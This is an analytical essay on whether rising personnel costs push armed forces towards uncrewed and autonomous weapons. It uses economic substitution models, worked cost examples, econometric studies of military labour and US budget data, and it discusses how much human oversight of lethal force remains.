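# Do costs push armed forces to replace people with autonomous systems?

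## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Within limits, armed forces can use more equipment and fewer people, or the reverse. For more than a decade, a number of military officials and analysts, many of them American, have argued that soldiers cost more each year while sensors, computers and small aircraft cost less. They conclude that armed forces will give more of their work to machines with nobody aboard, and eventually to machines that choose their own targets. If they are right, personnel costs and component prices will help determine how much control people keep over the use of force.

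On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The announcement shows that the United States takes these machines seriously, but not whether cost is the reason.

### Two statements of the claim

William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, made an early version of the claim in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, a speech that appeared in the Congressional Record of 16 October 1969. He said that machines were already saving manpower on the battlefield, as they were in the factory. He was confident that Americans would applaud developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine", and he expected the "automated battlefield" within ten years.

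Westmoreland's reasoning was about the work of finding the enemy. In Vietnam the army had plenty of firepower and helicopters, but it used much of its infantry to find the enemy and hold him in place until the guns could fire. If sensors and computers could track the enemy continuously, and shells could land within minutes, a commander would no longer need large forces to pin him down. This argument doesn't depend on soldiers' pay rising. Westmoreland also expected to keep highly mobile combat troops, and the system he described would assist a commander's decisions without taking them over.

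The version of the claim that puts cost near the centre came 45 years later, in *20YY* (2014), which Robert Work and Shawn Brimley wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that Work then led. They argued that the spread of precise guided weapons to other states and to armed groups would make future battlefields deadlier. A crewed aircraft, ship or vehicle that could survive there would need stealth, long range or elaborate defences, and would cost far more than the one it replaced. People were getting more expensive too. By Work and Brimley's figures, compensation per active-duty service member rose 57 percent after inflation between the fiscal years 2001 and 2012, or 4.2 percent a year. Over the same period, personnel's share of the Pentagon's base budget rose from 30 to 34 percent. They projected that it could reach 46 percent by 2021 even if growth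 in compensation slowed to 2.6 percent a year. They expected the United States to end up with fewer people and fewer crewed machines, and described using more uncrewed ones as "one potential answer".

In this account, the cost of pay and benefits shrinks the force with or without robots, and machines fill the gap. Work and Brimley also gave a second reason, "operational necessity", by which they meant that machines can go where the danger to a crew would be too high, react faster than people, and overwhelm a defence by numbers. The case for overwhelming a defence depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what an attack costs the attacker with what stopping or suffering it costs the defender. In Work and Brimley's example, a defender fires two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million each, at a single ballistic missile, and loses that contest in the long run. Cheap expendable machines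 would be worth having against such a defender even if the attacker's soldiers were unpaid.

The press mostly reported the half of the claim about budgets. In *Think Tank*, Weisgerber (2014) reported for Defense News that personnel costs and falling budgets could drive the Pentagon to replace humans with autonomous systems. The Pentagon was then considering cutting more than 100,000 people from the army alone. Work later became deputy secretary of defence, and CNAS described his paper as the intellectual foundation of the "third offset strategy", his effort to renew the American lead in military technology.

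Some senior officers reject the idea of replacing soldiers with robots. General James Rainey, then head of the command that plans the US Army's future forces, called it "misguided", according to AFCEA, a military electronics association.

### Uncrewed, remotely operated, autonomous

An *uncrewed system* is a vehicle or weapon with nobody aboard, whether or not a person steers it remotely. According to Work and Brimley, the first practical ones were torpedoes such as Robert Whitehead's, which ran on compressed air and travelled in a straight line at a preset depth. Nobody steered the torpedo once it was in the water, but it made no choices either and hit whatever was in its path.

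A person steers a *remotely operated* system from a distance and makes the decisions. Motorboats full of explosives appeared after the torpedo, and an operator guided them by radio or wire.

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some close-in defences on warships can do this in their fully automatic mode. A radar detects an incoming missile, a computer classes it as a threat, and the gun fires. These ships may have crews of several hundred, while a motorboat with nobody aboard may be controlled entirely by a remote operator. Whether a vessel has a crew therefore doesn't determine whether it or its weapons are autonomous.

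Engineers use "autonomous" more loosely. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015) defines an autonomous system as any machine that performs a task on its own once someone has activated it, which would include a drone that only lands itself. The narrower sense, which concerns targets, is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. International talks have no agreed definition, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). People routinely confuse these categories, so a headline about "autonomous weapons" may concern an aircraft that a pilot flies remotely. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses this confusion.

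*Human oversight* is the part a person plays in a machine's use of force. It is tightest when a person approves each attack, which military writers call having a human "in the loop". It is looser when a person supervises the machine's attacks and can stop them ("on the loop"), and loosest when a person only sets limits beforehand, such as an area and a type of target ("out of the loop"). The same naval gun could run in all three ways. A sailor might press a key for every burst, watch a screen with a hand near the override, or switch the gun on, set the sector it may fire into and leave. The level of oversight depends on settings and orders, so nobody can determine it from a list of equipment.

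### What a machine costs

*Unit cost* is the price of one more item, excluding the cost of operators, upkeep and development. *Life-cycle cost* is everything a system costs from development to disposal, including the cost of the people who run and maintain it. *Personnel cost* is what a force spends on the people who serve in it: pay, allowances, health care, housing, pensions, recruitment and training.

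In this invented example, a low purchase price is misleading. An army wants to watch a border from the air for ten years. It can buy a crewed light aircraft for $8 million or an uncrewed one for $2 million. Assume for now that both provide the same hours of surveillance. The crewed aircraft needs two pilots and three mechanics. The uncrewed one needs twelve people: two pilots on the ground, two camera operators, three people to launch and recover it, two technicians for the radio link and three mechanics. Each person costs $100,000 a year.

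| Ten-year cost, $ million | Crewed aircraft | Uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 8 | 2 |
| Share of development | 1 | 1 |
| People | 5 | 12 |
| Fuel, parts, links, disposal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **17** | **18** |
| Total if people cost 50 percent more | 19.5 | 24 |

The uncrewed aircraft costs a quarter as much to buy but more to own. The last row shows that when personnel costs rise, its disadvantage grows, because it needs more people. This is a problem for the usual argument, since rising personnel costs favour whichever system needs less labour, which is not necessarily the uncrewed one.

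The uncrewed aircraft becomes the cheaper option if it can stay up for twice as many hours with the same twelve people and the same running costs. The army then pays $9 million for surveillance that would cost $17 million with crewed aircraft. An uncrewed system can also be expensive to buy but cheap to run. Work and Brimley expected some advanced uncrewed systems to cost about as much to buy as crewed ones, and looked for savings in training and operations, where greater autonomy might reduce costs.

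### Five links

The claim is really a chain of five statements:

1. People grow dearer relative to machines.
2. Armed forces buy more uncrewed systems for that reason.
3. They then need fewer people for the same military result.
4. The machines act with less human direction.
5. Norms of human oversight, and arms control, weaken.

Westmoreland claimed only that fewer soldiers could achieve the same result. Work and Brimley went further, starting with pay and budgets and ending with a future in which fewer decisions require a human in the loop. They wrote that leaders would have to develop new norms of behaviour for crises in which uncrewed systems confront each other, but they did not predict that the rules would give way.

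While military pay was rising, by Work and Brimley's figures, the US Army was trying to buy a family of robots and mostly failing. Its Future Combat Systems programme was meant to link 14 crewed and uncrewed systems in one network. The technology did not exist, according to *Army Chief Wants Robotic Vehicles, AI for Future Battles* (2018), and after the army had spent billions, Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the programme's crewed vehicles in the 2010 budget. Arkin and Sukhatme write that the whole programme ended in 2009 and a small ground robot in 2011. They describe a gap in the development of standard robotic equipment afterwards, even though soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan had sought out small robots and used them heavily.

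Armed forces can also buy more autonomous systems for reasons unrelated to personnel costs. An account from the Hoover Institution attributes American investment in uncrewed technology to its backers' belief that the public would turn against wars with many casualties. A government that believes this will want drones even if recruits are plentiful and cheap.

An armed force may buy uncrewed systems to save on staff and then save nothing. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, warns that these systems do not lower costs by themselves if a force staffs and operates them as it would crewed ones. In bomb disposal, for example, a technician usually steers the robot, Arkin and Sukhatme write, so the army has moved a person away from the blast but still needs that person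 for the job. The robot saves lives, which is reason enough to buy it, but it doesn't reduce staffing. Often the result is *displacement of labour*, in which people move from one military task to another while the total needed stays the same. From the front line, this is hard to tell apart from a real saving.

A force can need fewer people for an attack even when people still direct its weapons. Work and Brimley explain that a force using unguided weapons often had to mass hundreds of platforms or release thousands of projectiles to get the effect it wanted. In 1943, German bombers sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with six radio-controlled glide bombs. People chose the target, and a crewman in the aircraft steered each bomb towards it. Guidance sharply reduced the effort behind each hit without handing any decision to a machine.

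Armed forces can also adopt autonomous systems without saving any staff. Navies use automatic guns because a missile may arrive faster than a sailor can react. Weak or jammed radio links, a familiar problem for drone operators in Ukraine, are another reason for autonomy that has little to do with pay.

Lawmakers sometimes respond to more capable machines by writing more rules, so the rules can get firmer even as human direction decreases. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that in June 2026, as the military was making more use of AI and autonomous weapons, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans. The Arms Control Association published *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) the following month. Such provisions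 still have to become law and be put into practice. The rules may also change for reasons unrelated to soldiers' pay. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year to keep pace with AI. Those reviews could loosen or tighten the policy.

### Which evidence tests which link

Budgets and price records over many years can show whether people are becoming more expensive relative to machines, but not whether armed forces replace people for that reason. The comparison has to be between personnel costs and the life-cycle costs of machines. It also has to account for improvements in the machines, since a drone whose range doubles at the same price has in effect become cheaper.

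Establishing motive requires programme documents and testimony in which officials give their reasons, or comparisons between countries that face similar threats but pay very different amounts for soldiers. Economists also estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how strongly the mix of people and equipment responds when their relative price changes. "Equipment" in these estimates may include trucks, tanks and crewed aircraft, so even a high elasticity would not show whether forces were turning to uncrewed systems in particular.

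Testing whether autonomous systems can do the same work with fewer people requires counting everyone involved, including mechanics, analysts and contractors, for each hour of surveillance or each target destroyed. A shrinking army is weak evidence that machines are replacing people. If Work and Brimley are right that payroll costs shrink the force with or without drones, troop numbers would fall and drone numbers rise even if no drone ever did a soldier's work.

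Evidence about human direction has to come from how units use their weapons: who picks the target, what an operator can still stop, and the *supervision ratio*, the number of machines one person oversees at once. For norms and arms control, the evidence is how the text of directives, laws and treaty drafts changes, and whether records show that armed forces obey them. Even a clear weakening would not by itself show that costs were the cause, because governments can fail to agree on a treaty for other reasons, such as rivalry or the lack of a shared definition.

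A count of drones bought does not, on its own, prove any of the five. Suppose an army buys 1,000 small drones a month one year and 10,000 a month the next. It may want to save on soldiers' wages. Or the enemy may be shooting down more drones, and the army is replacing losses it planned for (the military calls machines cheap enough to lose this way *attritable*). Its budget may have grown, or it may have found a task for drones that no soldier ever did. If each drone needs its own pilot, the army may have to recruit. The count also doesn't show who chooses the targets. Work and Brimley, who wanted the Pentagon to move faster towards robots, were wary of such totals too. American forces already had many thousands of uncrewed aircraft in 2014, but the two called the numbers "quite deceiving" because the military mostly treated those aircraft as adjuncts to crewed ones.

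## Economic theory and statistical estimates of substitution

To estimate the elasticity of substitution, economists treat military power as a product that governments make from people and equipment. Published estimates of governments' response to the price of soldiers range from almost zero to large.

### A formula for the mix of people and equipment

Call the number of people in a force L, its quantity of equipment K, and the military power they produce together M. A common way to connect the three is

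M = A [ a L^ρ + (1 − a) K^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

where A is the force's overall efficiency, a is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of people in producing power, and ρ governs how well equipment can stand in for people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because σ stays the same whether the force has many people and few machines or the reverse.

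Now let w be the yearly cost of one person and r the yearly cost of one unit of equipment. A force that wants a given amount of power for the least money will shift its spending until the last dollar spent on people adds as much power as the last dollar spent on equipment. Solving for that point gives the cost-minimising ratio:

L/K = [ (a / (1 − a)) × (r / w) ]^σ

If the cost of people doubles relative to that of equipment, r/w halves and the number of people per unit of equipment changes by a factor of 2^(−σ). The ratio of personnel spending to equipment spending, wL/rK, changes by a factor of 2^(1 − σ). The table shows the results for a hypothetical force that spent 40 percent of its budget on people before the change.

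| σ | Fall in people per unit of equipment | Personnel-to-equipment spending ratio (before = 1) | Personnel share of budget afterwards | Budget increase needed to keep the same number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 1.74 | 54% | 49% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 40% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 56% | 0.87 | 37% | 118% |

If the cost of each person doubles and σ is 1.2, the force cuts people per unit of equipment by about 56 percent. This cut outweighs the higher cost per person, so the ratio of personnel spending to equipment spending falls to 0.87 of its former level. If σ is 0.2, people per unit of equipment fall by only about 13 percent, and the spending ratio rises to 1.74 times its former level. Such a force resembles a fleet of tanks that each need a crew of four. A tank still can't run with two people when crews become more expensive, so pay takes up money that could have bought more tanks.

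The rising personnel share that Work and Brimley cited therefore fits poorly with the usual argument. In the model, if the share rises because people have become more expensive, σ is below 1 and people are hard to replace. Work and Brimley's figures allow a rough estimate of σ. Compensation rose 57 percent after inflation over eleven years, and the share rose from 30 to 34 percent. If the price of everything else the Pentagon bought kept pace with inflation, σ would be about 0.6. If that price rose 2 percent a year faster than inflation, σ would be about 0.2. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption about equipment prices. It is also rough because the share depends on decisions unrelated to pay, such as whether to buy a new fighter.

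The formula determines the ratio of people to equipment but not the size of the force. If a neighbour rearms and the government wants twice as much military power, it may hire more people even while giving each of them more equipment. In the example with σ at 1.2, the number of people rises if equipment grows to more than 2.3 times its former amount. With σ at 0.2, it rises if equipment grows by more than 15 percent. Cheaper machines can also lead a government to recruit more people, because they lower the price of military power and the government may decide to buy more of it.

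Military budgets and troop numbers tend to grow together. In *Military Spending and Personnel Dynamics*, Dobranschi and Pîrvuț (2025) studied 28 NATO countries between 2000 and 2021. Within a country, 1 percent more military spending was associated with 0.46 percent more active personnel, while equipment spending had no clear relation to personnel numbers. The larger budgets may not have caused the increase in personnel, since a government that decides to enlist more soldiers has to spend more. The regressions also use only 397 of the 616 possible country-years. They include the logarithm of net migration, which is undefined for negative numbers, so years in which more people left a country than arrived were probably dropped.

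Dobranschi and Pîrvuț also found that richer countries have fewer soldiers for the same military spending, with about 0.9 percent fewer active personnel for each 1 percent increase in GDP. Data covering a much longer period show a similar pattern.

### Two centuries of soldiers and incomes

The best evidence for a σ above 1 comes from *The rise and fall of armies* (Adams 2025). In a group of European countries, soldiers' share of the population rose for about nine hundred years and then fell for a hundred. Adams attributes both the rise and the fall to income growth. A poor country needs most of its people to farm. As farming improves, it can spare more of them for war, and armies grow. Later, each worker produces so much that the country gives up a lot of output for every soldier it enlists, so governments turn to equipment instead.

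The model derives the relative price of a soldier from productivity, not from pay scales or price lists for weapons. One worker makes Z units of goods a year, and a gun costs one unit. Turning a worker into a soldier therefore costs the country Z units, or Z guns, so if productivity doubles, the relative price of a soldier doubles too. In the data, GDP per head stands in for productivity.

Those data cover up to 146 countries from 1816 to 2007. One set of regressions relates soldiers' share of the population to GDP per head and its square, with a separate constant for each country. The share rises with income up to a point, then falls. This pattern is stronger when Adams includes only the years in which a country was at war.

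To estimate σ, Adams divides military spending as a share of GDP by soldiers as a share of the population, and relates the result to GDP per head. In the model, equipment per soldier is proportional to Z^σ. Dividing by Z to express it as a share of GDP gives Z^(σ − 1), so the slope on a logarithmic scale is σ − 1. The estimated slope is about 0.14, which puts σ near 1.15. Wartime years alone give a steeper but less certain slope, with σ at 1.24.

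These figures are only a little above 1, but the long-run prediction depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If it is above 1, soldiers' share of the population falls towards zero as incomes grow. If it is below 1, the share levels off at a positive number.

Features of the data could raise the slope even if no equipment replaced soldiers. Recorded military spending includes soldiers' pay, whereas the model's formula requires spending on equipment alone. When a country stops conscripting people at token wages and starts paying volunteers, its spending per soldier jumps even if their equipment stays the same. The troop counts also exclude contracted support staff, so an army that replaces its cooks with a catering firm appears to have replaced people with equipment.

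The other difficulty is that income has risen since 1816 alongside many other changes, including the spread of railways, missiles and nuclear weapons, so its effect is hard to isolate. Adams partly addresses this in an appendix, where related regressions include a separate effect for each year to control for anything that affected all countries alike. Spending per soldier still rises with income in these regressions. But year effects can't control for new weapons that reached rich countries first, as they usually did.

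### Britain, where the response almost disappears

*Capital-Labour Substitution in UK Armed Forces* (MacDonald, 2006) found the elasticity of substitution (σ) to be "some small positive number", much lower than earlier estimates.

*Capital-labour substitution in defence provision* (Smith, Humm and Fontanel, 1987) compared countries in 1976 and estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at about 0.6. Ridge and Smith (1991) used British records for 1953 to 1987 and estimated it at about 1. They had no figures for military pay, so they combined an equation for the forces' demand for people with one for the supply of recruits. This eliminated pay, and they derived σ from the combined equation.

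In a doctoral thesis, *Economics of Military Outsourcing* (2010), MacDonald built a series for military pay, which made it possible to estimate the supply of service personnel and the demand for them separately. The demand equation relates the number of personnel to the defence budget and to military pay after inflation. The supply equation relates it to military and civilian pay, unemployment, the number of 15- to 19-year-olds and the size of the forces in the two preceding years.

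Pay and the number of people in the forces influence each other. High pay may lead the forces to hire fewer people, but a shortage of recruits may also lead them to raise pay. MacDonald separates these effects with two-stage least squares, which uses factors that affect only the supply of recruits, such as civilian unemployment, to isolate changes in pay that the forces' demand for people did not cause. The equations also allow for a break in 1990, at the end of the Cold War.

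With 29 annual observations from 1970 to 2000, pay had no detectable effect on how many people the forces wanted. At a given budget, higher pay went with slightly more personnel rather than the expected decrease, but this could easily be due to chance. Taken literally, the estimate implies a negative σ, which is impossible for a force that minimises its costs by this formula. MacDonald interprets it as a σ close to zero. Extending the records to 2006 produced the same result.

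MacDonald acknowledges other problems with the model. After the Cold War, a 10 percent rise in civilian pay appears to increase the supply of military recruits by 46 percent, when it should reduce it, and MacDonald does not explain why. Tests on the longer sample suggest that the demand equation has the wrong form. MacDonald calls the results a useful "best guess".

| Study | Records | Method | σ |
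|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Comparison of countries, 1976 | Demand equation only | About 0.6 |
| Ridge and Smith | UK, 1953–87 | Supply and demand combined, no pay data | About 1 |
| MacDonald | UK, 1970–2000 and 1970–2006 | Supply and demand separate, with pay data | Near zero |
| Adams | Up to 146 countries, 1816–2007 | GDP per head as the price of a soldier | 1.15 to 1.24 |

The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. When pay rises, a navy can't redesign its existing frigates for smaller crews, but it can design the next class that way twenty years later. Year-to-year changes in one country mostly show what a force does with the equipment it already has, while two centuries of records include several complete replacements of that equipment. A low British figure and a higher long-run figure could therefore both be right.

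The price data may also partly explain the near-zero result. MacDonald had no series for equipment prices and assumed that the cost of military output as a whole changed at the same rate as prices in the general economy. Yet MacDonald notes in the thesis that the unit cost of new British equipment had been rising by at least 2 percent a year after inflation. If equipment and soldiers were becoming more expensive at about the same rate, the forces had little reason to change the mix, and the estimate may be near zero because the relative price hardly changed. The pay series also omits recruitment, training, housing and pensions, which can bring the full cost of employing someone to as much as twice basic pay. Measurement errors like these tend to bias an estimate towards zero.

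The studies also cover different years. Britain abolished conscription in 1960, in the middle of Ridge and Smith's sample. The forces then shrank and came to rely on volunteers, who had to be worth hiring at a market wage. In a method without pay data, the effects of that political decision could look like a response to price.

All the estimates also assume that armed forces try to minimise costs. MacDonald cites evidence that British forces employed more people than they needed, and points out that nobody in a defence ministry earns a profit by cutting the excess. A force that doesn't look for savings will show a low elasticity of substitution however good the available machines are.

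### When conscription ends

Under conscription, the defence budget understates the cost of a soldier, because the state pays conscripts less than they could earn elsewhere and they bear the difference. When a country switches to volunteers, the budgeted price of a soldier rises sharply, much as in the worked example. If σ were well above 1, personnel's share of the budget should then fall.

Ending conscription has mostly not shifted defence budgets from personnel to equipment. *From Conscription to Volunteers* (Bove and Cavatorta, 2010) examined how 13 NATO countries divided their defence budgets among personnel, equipment, infrastructure and other spending from 1970 to 2008. Its regressions allow for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given year. With a volunteer force, the personnel share was 1.9 percentage points higher, a difference small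 enough to be due to chance. The equipment share was 1.6 points lower, though that evidence is also weak. In the years after 1990 alone, ending conscription had no measurable effect on either share.

In the United States, which ended its draft in 1973, personnel accounted for 31.5 percent of military spending in 1970–73 and about 39 percent in the five years afterward, even though the forces were shrinking. The withdrawal from Vietnam at the same time makes the two periods harder to compare. In Spain, by contrast, the personnel share fell from 66 to 63 percent, while the equipment share rose from 13 to 24 percent.

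On average, the fall in the number of soldiers in these countries roughly offset the rise in their pay. This fits a σ near or below 1 better than one well above 1. The test is imperfect because volunteers stay longer and learn more than conscripts, so a government gets more for the higher wage. Many of the countries also cut their forces after the Cold War for strategic reasons.

Bove and Cavatorta nonetheless conclude that NATO forces came to rely less on soldiers and more on capital. Long-run budget shares support this conclusion for several countries. Between the early 1970s and 2004–08, the personnel share of Britain's military budget fell from 49 to 40 percent, while the equipment share rose from 17 to 23 percent. In Norway, the personnel share fell from 52 to 45 percent and the equipment share rose from 15 to 24 percent. The end of conscription can't explain these changes, because Britain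 had no conscripts at either date and Norway kept conscription throughout.

Labour costs may have contributed. There is no price index for military inputs, so Bove and Cavatorta use GDP per head as a stand-in for the cost of labour. Before 1990, GDP per head had no clear relation to the personnel share. After 1990, a 10 percent higher GDP per head was associated with a personnel share about 2.6 points lower. The share of the residual category, which covers operations and maintenance, rose by about 2.7 points, while equipment's share barely changed. The residual category includes fuel and repairs, and sometimes contractors doing work that soldiers used to do.

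Contractors and civilian staff also complicate the British figures, because MacDonald counts every input except service personnel as "capital". By this definition, a ministry that replaces a uniformed clerk with a civilian one has replaced labour with capital. The thesis put the elasticity of substitution between military and civilian labour close to zero, but *Labour substitution and the scope for military outsourcing*, which uses British records for 1970 to 2008, puts it at about 0.75, an estimate that is statistically consistent with 1.

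### Railways and missiles instead of wages

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) explains the rise and fall of large armies without reference to wages. Before the railway, a big army had to feed itself largely from the country it marched through, and Napoleon's troops kept moving partly because they would otherwise have starved. Trains could supply millions of men. A century later, guided weapons let states strike accurately from far away, so massing troops became less useful and more dangerous.

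Onorato and colleagues tested whether railways and cruise missiles changed the size of armies, using data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their February 2012 working paper gives results for 443 country-years in which a great power was at war. Armies were about 2 million larger after 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways in its Italian campaign. They were about 1.2 million smaller after 1970, the date chosen for the arrival of effective cruise missiles. Each additional thousand kilometres of track in a country was associated with about 44,000 more troops. Once the regressions include the length of track and whether a country had cruise missiles, the two dates lose most of their explanatory power, as expected if railways and missiles caused the changes.

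The evidence for railways is stronger than the evidence for cruise missiles, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and countries that acquired cruise missiles were also acquiring satellites, better radar and nuclear weapons. In a 2013 revision, Onorato and colleagues admit that they cannot be sure cruise missiles were independent of other influences on army size.

They also did not test wages directly. GDP per head appears only as a control, and in their ordinary regressions it has no clear relation to the share of the population under arms once railways and missiles are included. This is weaker evidence against Adams than it seems, because if the share first rises with income and then falls, a straight line fitted to the whole record may well be flat.

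The formula shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Guided weapons lower a, the weight of people in producing military power. If a/(1 − a) halves while prices don't change, people per unit of equipment fall by exactly as much as if people had become twice as expensive. Counts of soldiers and equipment would look the same in both cases. Good price records would distinguish them, but those don't exist for most of the past two centuries. The distinction matters for the claim about costs because, if technology was the main cause, armies would have shrunk even with soldiers' pay held down.

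### From equipment to autonomy

In all of these estimates, people operate most of the equipment. The records used by Adams, MacDonald, Bove and Cavatorta, and Onorato and colleagues end between 2000 and 2008, before small, cheap drones became common weapons.

Armed forces have also long had ways to save labour without autonomy. In *The Allocation of Military Resources*, a RAND Corporation paper, Cooper and Roll (1974) suggested using labour-saving equipment, replacing worn parts instead of repairing them, and doing less maintenance where the force could tolerate it. Replacing a whole radio in ten minutes instead of spending a day repairing it raises the ratio of equipment to people without giving a machine any decisions to make. Even a high and well-measured σ would therefore not show how much human oversight remains.

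A low σ in the past is also weak evidence about the future. As MacDonald acknowledges, the constant-elasticity formula holds σ fixed, and autonomy might change it. A task-based model, like those the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use to study automation in civilian industry, shows how it could. In this model, a unit assigns each of its jobs to people or a machine, whichever is cheaper, unless no machine can do it.

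A hypothetical reconnaissance unit has five necessary jobs: flying an aircraft, watching its video, launching and recovering it, repairing it, and approving targets. Each job would take 20 people at $100,000 a year, or $2 million in total. An autopilot already does the flying for $1 million. A machine could launch and recover the aircraft, but at $5 million it is too expensive. No machine can do the repairs, and the rules require people to approve targets. If the cost of a person doubles, 20 people cost $4 million, which is still less than the launch and recovery machine. Whether the unit replaces more people therefore depends on the software for watching video.

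| Software for watching video | People before the pay rise | People after it | σ over the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't exist | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Exists, costs $3 million a year | 80 | 60 | About 2.4 |
| Exists, costs $0.5 million a year | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Without the software, the unit has nothing to switch to and pays the higher wages. If the software costs $3 million, it is more expensive than 20 people before the pay rise and cheaper afterwards, so the unit switches. An economist who measures equipment by its yearly cost at unchanged prices would find that the unit's use of equipment responds strongly to pay. If the software costs $500,000, it has already replaced the 20 viewers at the old wage, so the pay rise changes nothing. The software then does a quarter of the unit's work even though σ is zero.

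So σ is high only while a machine costs about as much as the people it could replace. A technical advance can bring many jobs into that range at once, and then pay strongly affects whether machines replace people. It can also make machines so much less expensive than people that they replace them whatever soldiers earn. The British records can't show which will happen with software developed after the forces compiled them.

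Machines also create work for people, such as looking after the radio link of the uncrewed border aircraft. A task-based model counts this work as extra tasks, which is why a pay rise weakened the case for that aircraft.

The reconnaissance unit's software is not an autonomous weapon system, because it only watches video and people still approve every target. A rule requires people to do that job, whereas the repairs stay with people for a different reason. The cost of approving targets rises with pay. Once the software has replaced the viewers, the 20 people who approve targets make up a third of the staff instead of a quarter, and a commander who wants to save more has fewer other jobs to cut.

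## Budgets and prices: are people getting dearer and machines cheaper?

After inflation, an American service member costs nearly three times as much as in 1973, when the draft ended. An uncrewed aircraft can cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars to more than $200 million, and the expensive ones have not reliably become cheaper.

### What an American service member costs

The Congressional Budget Office's *Military Compensation* (2023) divides what the Pentagon spends on service members by the number who serve full time. After adjusting for inflation, the result was 184 percent higher in the 2024 budget request than in 1973, a rise of about 2 percent a year.

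Much of the growth came between 1999 and 2011, when the cost per person rose 70 percent, or about 4.5 percent a year. It then levelled off, and fell slightly between 2013 and 2021, while caps on federal spending were in place. Outside the 1999 to 2011 period, growth averaged about 1.3 percent a year.

The rapid rise in military compensation had political causes. Congress and the Pentagon began reforming the pay table in 2000, in 2002 they added health coverage for older military retirees, and in 2005 they raised the housing allowance to cover all of a typical rent. If military compensation had grown only as fast as the Pentagon's civilian staff's pay and benefits, it would have risen 29 percent between 1999 and 2011 instead of 70 percent.

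Work and Brimley wrote their paper soon after the burst, and other analysts projected the same trend forward. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why People Cost*, the defence analyst Todd Harrison calculated that personnel would take up the whole defence budget by 2039 if their cost kept growing at 4.2 percent a year and the budget stayed flat. Harrison didn't expect that to happen, and the growth had already slowed.

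*FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a Congressional Research Service note on the annual defence bill, cites a newer CBO estimate that the real cost per service member in the 2026 budget was 4.1 times the cost in 1970. This multiple is larger than the previous one partly because it starts from an earlier year, when the United States still drafted men at low pay. CBO may also have widened its definition of compensation, so the difference between the two multiples should not be read as a sudden jump in costs between 2024 and 2026.

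CBO also worked out the cost of two typical service members in 2023, an enlisted member (average age 22) and an officer (average age 28), both with dependents.

| Yearly cost in 2023 | Median enlisted member | Median officer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, housing and food allowances, tax advantage | $67,100 | $119,800 |
| Health care and other benefits while serving | $19,800 | $19,800 |
| Pension and health care after retirement | $23,500 | $40,900 |
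| **Total** | **$110,400** | **$180,500** |

Basic pay makes up only 30 percent of the enlisted member's total cost, so a 7 percent rise in basic pay, with pension contributions rising by the same percentage, would add about 3 percent to that total. Other components depend on rents and medical bills, which generals don't control. For 2026, the DoD Comptroller sets aside $7,961 per service member for health care after retirement.

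The biggest omission is veterans' benefits. Woodward (2026), in *Accrual Accounting for Veterans' Benefits*, estimates that each year of active service creates about $90,000 in future costs for the Department of Veterans Affairs. With that included, the enlisted member in the table would cost taxpayers roughly $200,000 a year. Because the Pentagon doesn't pay for these benefits, an officer who uses only its books to compare a soldier with a robot will greatly underestimate the soldier's cost, and will buy too few robots even where they would save public money.

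Pay is now rising again for the lowest ranks. CRS lists raises of 4.5 percent in January 2025, a further 10 percent that April and 3.8 percent in January 2026, a total of about 19 percent before inflation. For January 2027 the president proposed another 7 percent for junior enlisted members, against 3.6 percent under the usual formula. The Pentagon had concluded in its 2025 review of compensation that military pay was "more than adequate" compared with civilian pay, and that the costs of across-the-board raises outweighed their likely benefits. So the government chose to make part of the present increase without being forced to by the labour market.

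### A smaller share of a bigger budget

Personnel costs never came near the 46 percent of the base budget that Work and Brimley had thought they could reach by 2021. CBO calculates that compensation fell from 34 percent of the Pentagon's budget in 1980 to 27 percent in 2024, and attributes the fall to the smaller force. *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (CBO, 2026) gives later figures for the accounts that pay military personnel. These exclude most health care for serving members, so the shares below are not directly comparable with Work and Brimley's.

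| Budget | Personnel accounts | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 request, regular budget only | $194 billion | $848 billion | 23% |
| 2026 request, with extra funds from a 2025 law | $195 billion | $961 billion | 20% |
| 2027 request, with extra funds | $205 billion | $1,500 billion | 14% |
| 2027 Senate committee bill | $203 billion | $1,073 billion | 19% |

The "extra funds" come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by a simple majority. They account for much of the decline in the table. CBO found that 79 percent of the reconciliation money in the 2026 request was for developing and buying equipment, and less than 1 percent was for the personnel accounts. The 2027 total also depended on $350 billion from a new reconciliation law. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November 2026 that a bill of that size was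 "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

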